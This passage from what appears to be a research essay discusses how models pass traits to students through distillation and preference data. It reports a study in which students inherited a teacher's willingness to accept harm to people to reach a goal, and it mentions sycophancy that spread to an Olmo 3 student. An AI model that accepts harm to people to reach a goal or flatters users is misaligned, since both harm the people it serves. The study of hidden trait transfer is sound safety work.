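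Ordinary text seems to pass on more of a model's traits to an unrelated model than numbers do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3 32B, one more willing to accept harm to people to reach a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the students trained only on the correct answers. On a test that asks a model to choose between its goal and avoiding harm, the teachers avoided harm 25% and 56% of the time. Students built on a model from a different family, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, avoided it 28% and 52% of the time. SFT alone therefore moved the students most of the way to their teachers' rates.

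Much of this came from about 2% of the words, where the two teachers would have continued differently. Leaving those words out of the training loss cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, while leaving out random words didn't reduce it. The students also picked up the disposition through on-policy distillation, in which they saw none of the teachers' text. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and refusal of openly harmful requests didn't change consistently even with the Qwen teachers.

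Tang and Yen deliberately increased the difference between their teachers, and two ordinary teachers may differ much less. But the study's results show that a trait that appears after preference tuning need not have come from the comparisons. It may even come from an earlier training stage. Later DPO on safety pairs made the students more inclined to avoid harm, but students of the harm-accepting teacher remained 7 to 13 points behind students of the unmodified teacher.

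### What a transferred trait can diagnose

A trait is most informative when it is unrelated to quality and researchers know how common it is in the student before tuning and in the two models that wrote the answers. Researchers could plant a trait, such as a fondness for owls, in one or both of those models, leave the labels unchanged, and see which students acquire it.

| Authors with the trait | If the student imitates the chosen author | If it learns what distinguishes the authors | If it learns only the intended preference |
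|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen only | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Rejected only | No change | Falls | No change |
| Both | Rises | No change | No change |

The run with two sycophantic Llama models comes close to the last row, and its small rise of 1.3 points counts against imitation. The middle column describes a third possibility besides imitation and preference learning. A student can learn to recognise who wrote an answer and move toward whatever is typical of that author. It may then show some habit more often than the author does, as the Olmo 3 student did, without gaining the author's skill or the preference the developers intended.

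The absence of a trait is weaker evidence. A student may copy a teacher's style without its other dispositions, as the unchanged refusals in Tang and Yen's experiment suggest. The presence of a trait also doesn't show that the rest of the gain is spurious. The Qwen pairs that made Olmo 3 more sycophantic also improved its mathematics and coding, and the contrast between the two models that wrote them probably produced both effects.
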